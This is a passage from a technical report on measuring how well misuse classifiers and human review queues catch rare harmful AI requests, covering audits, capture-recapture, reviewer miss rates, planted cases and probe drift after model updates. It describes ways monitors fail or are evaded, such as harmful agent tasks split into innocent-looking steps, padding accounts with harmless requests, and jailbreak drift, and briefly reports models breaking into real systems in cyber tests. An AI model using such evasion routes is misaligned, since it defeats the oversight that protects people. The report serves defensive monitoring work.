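The model is the same in every row. Its highest AUC, 0.872, comes from the sample with the fewest defaults, and someone who saw only that figure would think the model much better than it is. The interval for the accuracy ratio is twice as wide as the one for the AUC, because AR = 2·AUC − 1. With 10 defaults, it runs from 0.50 to 0.99.

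These intervals assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which Engelmann and colleagues consider a good approximation with about 50 defaults or more. They compared it with bootstrapping, which draws thousands of samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the AUC for each. With 10 defaults, bootstrapping gave an interval of 0.738 to 0.967, fairly close to the one based on the normal distribution.

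One classifier can be better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap. On the full data, Engelmann and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.812 and a close variant had 0.808, with intervals that almost coincided. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0007, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. Both models had scored the same companies, so their AUCs would tend to rise and fall together across resamples, and the best model would come out ahead in almost every one. With only 100 defaults, the same test found no significant difference.

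McNemar's test compares two classifiers' capture rates at a fixed budget by counting only the harmful items that one captures and the other misses. Suppose classifier A captures 60 of 100 harmful test items and a rival captures 52. Their separate intervals, about 50% to 70% and 42% to 62%, overlap heavily. If both capture the same 50 items, A alone captures 10 and the rival alone captures 2. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 only about 4% of the time. If they shared only 31 captures, the disagreements would split 29 to 21, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 32% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so the developer has to keep the results for each item to run the test.

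Ash and Hughes-Oliver found that McNemar's test misses some real differences between classifiers because it doesn't account for each classifier's cutoff also coming from the data. In simulated libraries of 150,000 compounds, 0.2% of them active, their own test detected differences more often without more false alarms. For a misuse queue, McNemar's test probably misses few additional differences. The adjustment for setting the cutoff from data depends on the share of items near the cutoff that are harmful. If that share is 6%, as in A's queue, and a full day's traffic sets the cutoff, the adjustment changes the variance of the capture rate by only about 3%.

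### Extending the curve beyond the data

With 1,000 harmless items, a developer can measure false-positive rates down to about 1%, but the team's budget requires 0.01%. The developer could fit a smooth curve to the measured part of the ROC curve and extend it to 0.01%, but these items are too few to check the extension. Gao cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that models monitors' ROC curves as straight lines when both axes show log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

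The predicted capture rate can depend heavily on which formula the developer chooses. Suppose a classifier captures 90% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 70% at 1%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a straight line through these points on log-odds axes predicts a capture rate of 15%. The usual formula for normally distributed scores predicts 31%, and a straight line on ordinary logarithmic axes predicts 42%. All three curves pass exactly through both measured points.

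The formulas can agree and still be wrong. Classifier B captures 91% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 10% and 90% at 1%. From those two points, all three formulas predict that B will capture between 88% and 89% at its cutoff for 1,000 reviews, but it actually captures 20%. B's queue is filled with harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which make up too little of the traffic to affect the curve at a false-positive rate of 1%.

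Gao sets thresholds only from observed scores, without extrapolating. A developer with access to the service's traffic rarely needs to extrapolate the horizontal axis, because estimating x requires no labels and scoring another million requests takes only computing time. More traffic does not reduce the vertical error, which depends on how many realistic harmful requests the developer can find.

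## Unreviewed requests and reviewers' mistakes

In live use, a team learns which requests are harmful only by reading them. After a day with classifier A, the team can calculate the queue's precision but not the capture rate, because nobody has counted the 40 harmful requests that went unread.

This makes a classifier's blind spots hard to notice. Suppose the service also receives 400 harmful requests a day in a language that classifier A handles badly, and A gives them all low scores. The true capture rate falls from 60% to 12%, but the queue still contains 60 harmful requests among 1,000.

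In 2026, Anthropic searched records of its models' cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. SecurityWeek reports that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a separate batch that contained a fourth, and the scan's results did not show that a batch was missing. Anthropic found the batch in August while compiling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

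Some traffic never enters the ranking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and no flagged exchange from those platforms reached a reviewer. A capture rate for the review queue would leave out that traffic.

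### Random audits

The simplest way to estimate the number of misses is to read a random sample of the unreviewed requests. With classifier A, about 1 in 250,000 unreviewed requests is harmful, so a sample of 100,000 would contain 0.4 harmful requests on average, and about two samples in three would contain none.

If the sample contains no harmful requests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 3 in 100,000, or about 300 misses a day, by the same reasoning that gives the minimum sample for setting a threshold. The capture rate could therefore be anywhere from 60/360, about 17%, to 100%. If the sample contained one harmful request, the best estimate would be 100 misses a day, but the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 560, and the capture rate could be anywhere from 10% to 96%.

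The whole team would need 100 days to read 100,000 requests. If it spent a tenth of its time on the audit, it would need almost three years and would find six fewer harmful requests in the queue each day. The audit would still be likely to expose a large blind spot. With the 400 extra requests in the badly handled language, the sample would contain 4.4 harmful requests on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%.

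Lawyers use the same method, which they call an elusion test, to check whether one side in a lawsuit has handed over all the relevant documents. A decision summarised by the law firm Sidley describes the test as a review of a random sample from the "null set", which contains the documents that matched no search term and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. In that case, a patent dispute over cooling fans worn around the neck, the null set held 590,706 documents. According to the court record on FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 included two relevant ones. Scaled up, that suggests about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

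Elusion tests are more informative when relevant documents are fairly common. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*, a guide for specialists in electronic evidence, works through a case in which reviewers have found about 4,000 relevant documents. A sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three more relevant ones. This puts the number missed between 60 and 810, and recall between 83% and 99%. About 3% of the documents in that case are relevant, which is 3,000 times the share of harmful requests in the running example. A misuse team that read 1,078 unreviewed requests and found none harmful could rule out only capture rates below 0.2%.

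### Sampling more heavily below the cut-off

A classifier's misses often have fairly high scores, so an audit can find more of them by taking more of its sample from just below the cut-off. This makes the sample unrepresentative, but the developer can correct for that by giving each harmful request in it an inverse-probability weight, which is one divided by the request's chance of selection. A request that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 requests.

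This can help a lot with classifier B, because 70 of its 80 misses are among the next 99,000 or so requests on its list. The other ten are scattered over the remaining 9.9 million. A simple random audit of 100,000 requests would find 0.8 of the 80 misses on average. If the developer instead took 50,000 requests from the 99,000 just below the cut-off and 50,000 from the rest, the first half of the sample would contain about 35 harmful requests. Each would count as about two, since about half of the 99,000 were sampled, which gives an estimate of 70 misses in that group.

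The second half would usually contain no harmful requests. In about one audit in 20 it would contain one, which would count as about 200 and raise the estimate to around 270. Over many audits the estimates would average 80, the correct figure, but nearly every audit would give a figure that is too low or much too high. The design measures near misses well but checks for blind spots less well than the simple audit does. If the second half contains no harmful request, the developer can rule out only that there are more than 600 misses among the low-scoring requests, twice the limit from the simple audit.

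It doesn't help with classifier A, whose 40 misses are spread at random through the unread traffic. The audit would still find 0.4 harmful requests on average, and the uneven weights would make the estimate less precise.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates what share of all views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with its risk score from existing safety classifiers. The score does not affect the item's label, and the system adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking items can be selected. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based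 on views alone.

Dobi and colleagues also simulated a site where 0.5% of items were violations, 500 times the rate of harmful requests in the running example. Using the risk score made the 95% interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on risky items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then had very large weights. A less accurate risk score widened the intervals by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average.

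### Comparing independent detectors

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and later catching a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the whole population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula for this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs. If the first search finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂, and both find n₁₂ of the same ones, the estimated total is

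N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

A misuse team could treat two classifiers, A and B, as the two searches. Suppose reviewers read the top 1,000 requests on each list and find 60 harmful ones on A's and 20 on B's, with 12 on both. The estimated total is 60 × 20/12, or 100. A's estimated capture rate is 60%, because A's list included 12 of the 20 harmful requests found on B's. Reading B's list as well takes at most one extra day instead of 100, and reviewers find eight harmful requests that A missed.

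The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

| Harmful requests on both lists | Estimated total | A's estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 30% |
| 12 | 100 | 60% |
| 18 | 67 | 90% |

Chance alone can change the overlap a good deal. With only 20 finds on B's list, the 95% interval for A's capture rate runs from roughly 40% to 80%. A more serious problem is that the two searches may not be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) explains that searches are independent when one searcher's finding an item does not change the other's chance of finding it. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), on counting deaths in the Gaza conflict, notes that the classic method also assumes that the population stays the same between searches, that every member has the same chance of capture, and that nobody makes mistakes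 when matching the two lists.

A misuse team can easily meet two of these conditions, because both classifiers score the same day's traffic and every request can carry an identifying number. Equal chances and independence are much less likely to hold. A blunt request for a weapon is easier for any classifier to catch than one disguised as fiction, so two classifiers tend to catch the same blunt requests. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the capture rate looks better than it is. If neither classifier can process the language of the 400 extra requests, none of those requests affects the estimate.

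The method works better the more the second search differs from the first. Reports from other companies or the police could serve as the second search, since they don't depend on a text classifier. But these reports may mostly concern crimes that succeeded, and so miss many harmful requests that didn't lead to one.

### Labels from language models

A language model can label far more requests than people can. Dobi and colleagues use one to label their samples. Their system handles more than a million items a day and costs about 95% less per label than human review. Before launching a measurement, they compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and afterwards they keep sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

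With rare violations, false positives do most of the damage. The share of items that the model labels as violations is the x in the formula for the capture-rate curve, calculated with the model's own TPR and FPR. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of items are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If it recognises 90% of violations, the measured share is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. Solving the formula for π gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

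π = (x − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When harm is this rare, the correction requires a very accurate estimate of the FPR. Of the requests that classifier A leaves unread, 0.0004% are harmful, but the same language model would label 0.10036% as harmful. If a human check put the FPR at 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be minus 70 harmful requests a day.

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The developer averages the machine labels over all the data, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample that people have also read. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is. But if people check 10,000 random requests in this example, the standard error is about 3,200 requests a day, while the number being estimated is 40. The sample is too small to measure the model's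 errors precisely when it mislabels about one request in a thousand.

Having people read every request the model flags is more efficient. Suppose the model labels a random million of the unread requests. It flags about 1,000 harmless ones and, on average, 3.6 of the 4 harmful ones, and reviewers can read them all in a day. False positives no longer matter because reviewers remove them. If reviewers confirm four harmful requests, A's capture rate is probably between 35% and 83%. This range is much narrower than the one from the random audit, and it takes a hundredth of the reading.

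That range assumes that the model recognises 90% of the harmful requests that classifier A missed, which may be optimistic. Those requests are probably harder to recognise than average, and a language model may miss the same kinds of requests as the classifier. To check the 90% figure, people would have to read requests that the model cleared, among which harmful ones are even rarer.

Studies of real AI conversations have the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations in which relying on AI may weaken people's own judgement. It compared its classifiers' severity ratings with one human labeller's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. Validation was more limited for the rarest category, in which the weakening had actually happened, because there were so few cases.

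### Published prevalence estimates

To estimate prevalence, a developer can add the number of harmful requests that reviewers found to the estimated number they missed, then divide by the total number of requests. Few developers publish such figures for misuse, but some have published them for other rare events.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives first estimates for three kinds of conversation.

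| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The definitions differ slightly between the two columns. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added to get a total.

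OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that the estimates may "change materially" as its methods and its users' behaviour change. In a footnote, it adds that detecting a useful share of the conversations means accepting some false positives. It doesn't publish margins of error or the detector's error rates. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.01% even if no message showed signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates may be right, but readers can't tell whether the true figures are half or twice as large.

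*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved per 100,000 of its turns in real use, with error bars from a formula that accounts for sample size. If the labels are wrong in a consistent direction, a larger sample makes the error bars shorter without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

### Reviewers miss harmful requests too

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful request they read. If they recognise only a share h of them, then

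effective capture rate = C(b) × h

If h is 70%, classifier A's effective capture rate is 60% × 0.7, or 42%. Of 100 harmful requests, reviewers act on 42, clear 18 by mistake, and never see the other 40.

These mistakes also distort the audits. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers judged relevant and those they judged irrelevant. In the running example, a developer who correctly estimated the 40 unread harmful requests but forgot the 18 wrongly cleared ones would calculate recall as 42/82, or 51%, instead of 42%.

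Rechecking cleared requests also finds more harmful ones with little extra reviewing. The 958 requests that A's reviewers cleared include 18 harmful ones, about 1 in 53, compared with 1 in 250,000 in the unread traffic. But a second reviewer may overlook many of the same harmful requests. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss the targets that the first had missed.

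### The low-prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images for a target in a simulated airport baggage screening task, and varied how often the target appeared. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

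Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal hospital work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a test, but Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they think the patients are real.

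The effect may be larger for rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items could also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

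*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. In ROC terms, they moved to a stricter threshold on the same curve, with more misses and fewer false alarms. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

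For a misuse team, the relevant prevalence is the share of harmful requests in the review queue (its precision), not in all traffic. This is 6% with classifier A and 2% with classifier B, close to the 2% to 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed. A better ranking may therefore both put more harmful requests in front of reviewers and make each one easier to notice. Harmful requests may be harder to notice in a random audit of unread requests, where only 1 in 250,000 is harmful. If reviewers recognised 27% of those, as the players did with the rarest items, finding none in a sample of 100,000 would rule out more than about 1,100 misses, rather than more than 300.

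These experiments used pictures, while misuse reviewers mostly judge the meaning of text, and the low-prevalence effect can reverse when people sort items into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people judged items one at a time and never learned whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline items as belonging to it. With immediate feedback, they became stricter instead. Feedback after every item also enlarged the low-prevalence effect in the visual searches. Misuse reviewers rarely get immediate feedback, so they may miss less than the laboratory figures suggest and flag more borderline requests, but only a test on the reviewers themselves would settle this.

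### Planting known cases in the queue

A developer can run that test by adding known harmful requests to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers recognise 70 of 100 planted requests, h is about 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. Airports do something similar with software that projects images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners which images were fake.

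Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either scattered through the task or together in the middle, raised the share of real targets that the students found. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In later experiments the students searched for two different letters, and the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. The improvement seemed to come from students believing that targets were more common, not from the feedback alone.

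Chen and Howe had less success. Using volunteers and simplified images, they compared planting cases with the Australian practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. With planting, each image had one first reader instead of two, and volunteers spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the second, more realistic experiment, volunteers with planted targets found more real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. For a misuse team, more false alarms could still be acceptable if a second person checks each request before the developer bans anyone.

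Planted requests take reviewers' time away from real ones. If 50 of the 1,000 daily reviews go to planted requests, classifier A's reviewers read about 57 real harmful requests instead of 60. They would have to raise their hit rate from 70% to about 74% to find as many as before. A developer who only wants to measure h could plant far fewer, perhaps five a day for a month.

The choice of planted requests matters more than their number. Reviewers who often see planted requests about explosives may become better at noticing explosives but no better at noticing fraud, as the experiments with two letters suggest. Obvious cases would also make h look too high. A developer can measure the effective capture rate in one step by sending planted requests through the classifier instead of putting them straight into the queue. But people can only plant kinds of misuse they already know about, so a random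 audit, despite the reviewing it requires, remains the only one of these methods that gives every unread request a known and equal chance of discovery.

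## Units of review, severity and change over time

So far in this report, each review has covered one request, and every harmful request has counted equally. Many teams work differently. OpenAI's staff, for example, review accounts and conversations. A classifier's capture-rate curve can change greatly when the unit of review changes or when severe requests count for more than minor ones, and any of these curves can become outdated.

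### From requests to accounts

A low false-positive rate per request can still bring a large share of harmless users to the reviewers' attention. If each of n harmless requests has a chance p of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao applies this formula to AI agents that get several attempts at a task. At a false-positive rate of 5% per attempt, 23% of harmless tasks with five attempts set off at least one alarm, rising to 40% with ten attempts and 64% with twenty. The formula also applies to accounts. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per request, close to classifier A's, a harmless account with 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 million per request.

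In practice, alarms are rarely independent. A chemistry teacher who asks one suspicious-looking question will probably ask more, so false alarms tend to fall on fewer accounts than the formula predicts. Gao points out that without independence, the rate per task can be anywhere from p to n × p, which is 0.01% to 10% for the account with 1,000 requests. Testing more single requests does not narrow this range, so the developer has to measure false alarms on whole accounts.

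To redraw the curve per account, the developer gives each account one label and one score. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) does this for payment cards. A card counts as fraudulent if any of its transactions is, and its score is the highest score among its transactions. The horizontal axis then becomes the share of accounts reviewed, and the vertical axis the share of harmful accounts found.

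Prevalence and the review share change as well. Suppose the day's ten million requests come from a million accounts, 51 of which sent something harmful. Prevalence is then about 1 in 20,000, five times the prevalence among requests. If an account takes five times as long to review as a request, the team can review 200 accounts, which is a review share of 1 in 5,000.

Counting harmful accounts instead of harmful requests can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose one account sent 50 of the day's 100 harmful requests and 50 other accounts sent one each. If the 60 harmful requests in classifier A's queue include all 50 from the busy account, A has found 11 of the 51 harmful accounts, or 22%. If the 20 in B's queue include one from that account, B has found 20 accounts, or 39%. A team that bans accounts would do better with B, although B finds a third as many harmful requests.

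The busy account also makes the capture rate per request much less certain. If a classifier catches either all of an account's harmful requests or none of them, the effective number of independent harmful requests is

(Σmᵢ)² / Σmᵢ²

where mᵢ is the number of harmful requests from account i. Here that is 10,000/2,550, or about 4. The standard error of a 60% capture rate rises from 5 percentage points to 25. If the classifier catches some of an account's requests and misses others, the effective number is somewhere between 4 and 100. Resampling whole accounts, instead of single requests, gives an interval that allows for this.

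Taking the highest transaction score is only one way to score an account. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared several ways, using data from a payments company whose investigators could check 100 cards a day. In one example, the first card has transactions with scores of 0.90 and 0.83, and the second has 0.88 and 0.87. The first card ranks higher by highest score, but the second ranks higher by a weighted average that favours high scores, 0.88 to 0.87, because both of its transactions have high scores. Adding a transaction with a score of 0.20 lowers the second card's average to 0.74.

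A misuser could lower such an average by sending harmless requests between the harmful ones. Harmless requests can't lower an account's highest score, but ranking by that score gives busy harmless accounts more chances to reach the queue. In Carcillo and colleagues' tests, ranking cards by their highest score gave the best precision among the 100 checked each day, while the weighted average clearly made detection worse.

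Some harm is visible only in a whole conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. At a false-positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor that read each of the agent's messages on its own caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, compared with 94% when the same model also read everything that came before. A curve based on individual requests would include little of this harm, because each request may be harmless on its own.

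### Counting harm instead of requests

A severity-weighted curve has the summed harm of the requests found on its vertical axis, as a share of the total:

severity-weighted capture = harm in the reviewed requests / harm in all requests

Banking has a similar measure, the "loss capture ratio", for checking models of how much a lender loses when a borrower defaults. Li, Bhariok and colleagues discuss it in *Validation techniques and performance metrics for loss given default models*.

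Suppose that 10 of the day's 100 harmful requests are grave and 90 are minor. If a minor request counts as one unit of harm and a grave one as ten, the total is 190 units. If classifier A finds 2 grave requests and 58 minor ones, it captures 78 units, or 41%. If classifier B finds 8 grave and 12 minor, it captures 92 units, or 48%. B scores higher whenever a grave request counts for more than about 7.7 minor ones. Nobody can measure that ratio precisely for misuse, so publishing the break-even point may be more useful than publishing a score based on one chosen weight.

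The random ranker's average curve is still the diagonal, but the perfect ranker now ranks the worst cases first. In this example, it captures 53% of the harm in the first ten reviews and the rest in the next 90. The ceiling for a small team is therefore higher than b/π, and normalised capture has to use the new ceiling. The accuracy ratio no longer equals 2·AUC − 1, because the order of the harmful requests among themselves now matters. But at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that order barely affects the area, so a weighted accuracy ratio has the same weakness as the ordinary one.

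Fraud researchers can weight each fraud by the money involved. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) measured "dollar recall", the share of all fraudulent money that is in the transactions investigators review. On real online purchases, reviewing the 1% with the highest fraud scores caught 18.8% of the fraudulent money. Multiplying each score by the purchase amount, without retraining the model, raised this to 38.4%. There were about 1,180 reviews for 4,064 frauds, so no ranking could have caught more than about 29% of the frauds by number.

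The reordering that produced this gain also lowered average precision, which counts all frauds equally, from 0.548 to 0.307, and cut the fraudulent share of the money under review from 89% to 33%. A milder version, which multiplied the score by the square root of the amount, caught 33.5% of the fraudulent money with an average precision of 0.457. Giving large frauds more weight during training caught at most 24.2%. On a second, synthetic dataset, the plain ranking already caught 99% of the fraudulent money, so reordering could add almost nothing.

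Multiplying scores by severity makes the size of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose one request has a score of 0.9 and a severity of 1, and another has a score of 0.3 and a severity of 10. The products are 0.9 and 3, so the second request is ranked first. But if the true chances of harm are 6% and 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.06 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the first request should be ranked first. Wu treats the product only as a ranking signal because the model's scores were not calibrated probabilities.

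### What a review can achieve and what it costs

A very harmful request may still be a poor use of a reviewer's time if there is nothing left to do about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* puts this into a formula:

review value = risk × affordance × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, and affordance is how easily a reviewer could correct it. The paper is about wrong answers from language models, not misuse.

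The paper's main test allowed 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Ranking by review value left 60.0% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by risk left 60.5%, but the two queues contained different errors. After repairs, 71.6% of the wrong answers were still uncorrected with the review-value ranking, compared with 88.1% with the risk ranking. About 102 answers were corrected with the review-value ranking and about 43 with the risk ranking.

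The review-value queue had this advantage because it ranked easily fixed errors higher. In one run, it included 93% of the wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the source table, and none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. Many of the more serious errors were hard to fix, so the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed rose from 54.9% to 66.8%. A team that cared most about severity would have preferred the risk ranking.

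The benchmark was also favourable to the idea. Its designers created the errors, set affordance by hand for each type of error, and credited repairs by fixed rules based on much the same types, with no human reviewers involved. When they raised each of the two ratings that make up affordance by 0.2, the advantage disappeared: the ranking that used affordance left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for the risk ranking. The test therefore shows that two queues with the same capture rate can differ greatly in what reviewers accomplish, but not how large the difference would be for a misuse team. For such a team, affordance might be high for an account that is still active and low for a user who got an answer and left.

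When some cases take longer to review than others, the horizontal axis should show reviewers' hours. Choosing the best set of cases is then a knapsack problem, which means packing the most value into a limited space. The formula divides by review time, which gives the simple rule of taking the cases with the most value per minute first. This rule can miss the best set. Suppose a reviewer has an hour, and one case takes 40 minutes and is worth 9 points, while two others take 30 minutes each and are worth 6 points each. A reviewer following the rule would take the 40-minute case and have no time for either of the others, although the two shorter cases together are worth 12 points.

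This hardly matters when there are many short reviews, because the rule never loses more than the value of the first case that doesn't fit. It could matter for a team with time for only three or four long account investigations a day.

### Reviews that come too late

Capture rates count a harmful request as found even if the reviewer reads it after the harm is done. In the running example, reviewers read the list at the end of the day. If half of the 60 users whose requests A catches could act on the answer within hours, only 30% of the day's harmful requests reach a reviewer in time.

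An account's highest score can hide how late the model detected the harm. A user who sends 50 harmful requests may get the highest score on the last one, after the service has answered the other 49. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* therefore includes an "early" version of its measure, in which a compromised card gets the score of its first fraudulent transaction. A model does well on this version only if it recognises the fraud from the start.

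To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful agent transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful to the step that completed the goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm.

At a false-positive rate of up to 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful split-up tasks, but their first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps. If such an alarm triggers automatic blocking, it stops an agent before it has done anything wrong. In a review queue, an early alarm may be useful if the reviewer keeps watching the case, but a reviewer who finds nothing harmful yet may clear the case and not return to it.

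### Model updates and changing misuse

A probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's activations, can behave differently after the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the running example, that rise would increase alerts from about 100,000 to 1.5 million a day.

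A fixed budget prevents this overload. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the same 1,000 requests stay at the top of the list and the capture rate does not change. Shire and Kim got a similar result by using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold, which brought average false-positive rates back to within 4% of the target in all nine comparisons of their first phase.

Neither remedy helps if the update makes the ranking worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two open models after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, hardly affected the probes, but fine-tuning affected them much more. Across all the updates, probes that detect harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in capture rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The 10-point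 figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless items, and 1% of those is only one or two. Still, a team with a fixed budget would have the same workload even as the ranking got worse.

Users' behavior also changes over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of chatbot requests from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, retraining it every week on its own labels, without new human labels, raised the capture rate from 95.8% to 99.7%. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a public website, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Users who notice which requests get accounts banned would probably adapt faster.

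### How long a fall in capture takes to notice

Suppose users learn to rephrase their requests, and classifier A's capture rate falls from 60% to 40%. The team still reads 1,000 requests a day, but finds 40 harmful ones instead of 60. If harmful requests arrived independently, chance alone would move the daily count by about 8 either way, so the team would probably notice the drop within a day or two. But it wouldn't know the reason, because it would also have found 40 if the capture rate had stayed at 60% and the number of harmful requests had dropped from 100 to 67.

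To tell these apart, the developer needs harmful requests that it knows about whether or not the classifier ranks them highly, such as planted requests or reports from outside. If p₀ is the old capture rate and p₁ the new one, the number of such requests needed is about

n = ((1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall from 60% to 40%, n is about 47. A classifier that still captured 60% would catch about 28 of the 47, give or take 3, while one that captured 40% would catch about 19.

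That assumes the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate also comes from a sample, the developer needs about 97 known harmful requests from before the change and 97 from after it.

| Known harmful requests a day | Days to detect the fall, old rate known exactly | Days to detect the fall, old rate from an equal sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 97 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

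These times are minimums because they assume independent requests and a single test at the end. If the requests come from a few accounts, the effective number of requests is smaller and the wait is longer. Testing every day increases the risk of a false alarm unless the developer requires stronger evidence each time. Random audits of unread traffic are far too slow for this purpose, since distinguishing 60 misses a day from 40 would take about nine million reads, or 25 years of the whole team's work.

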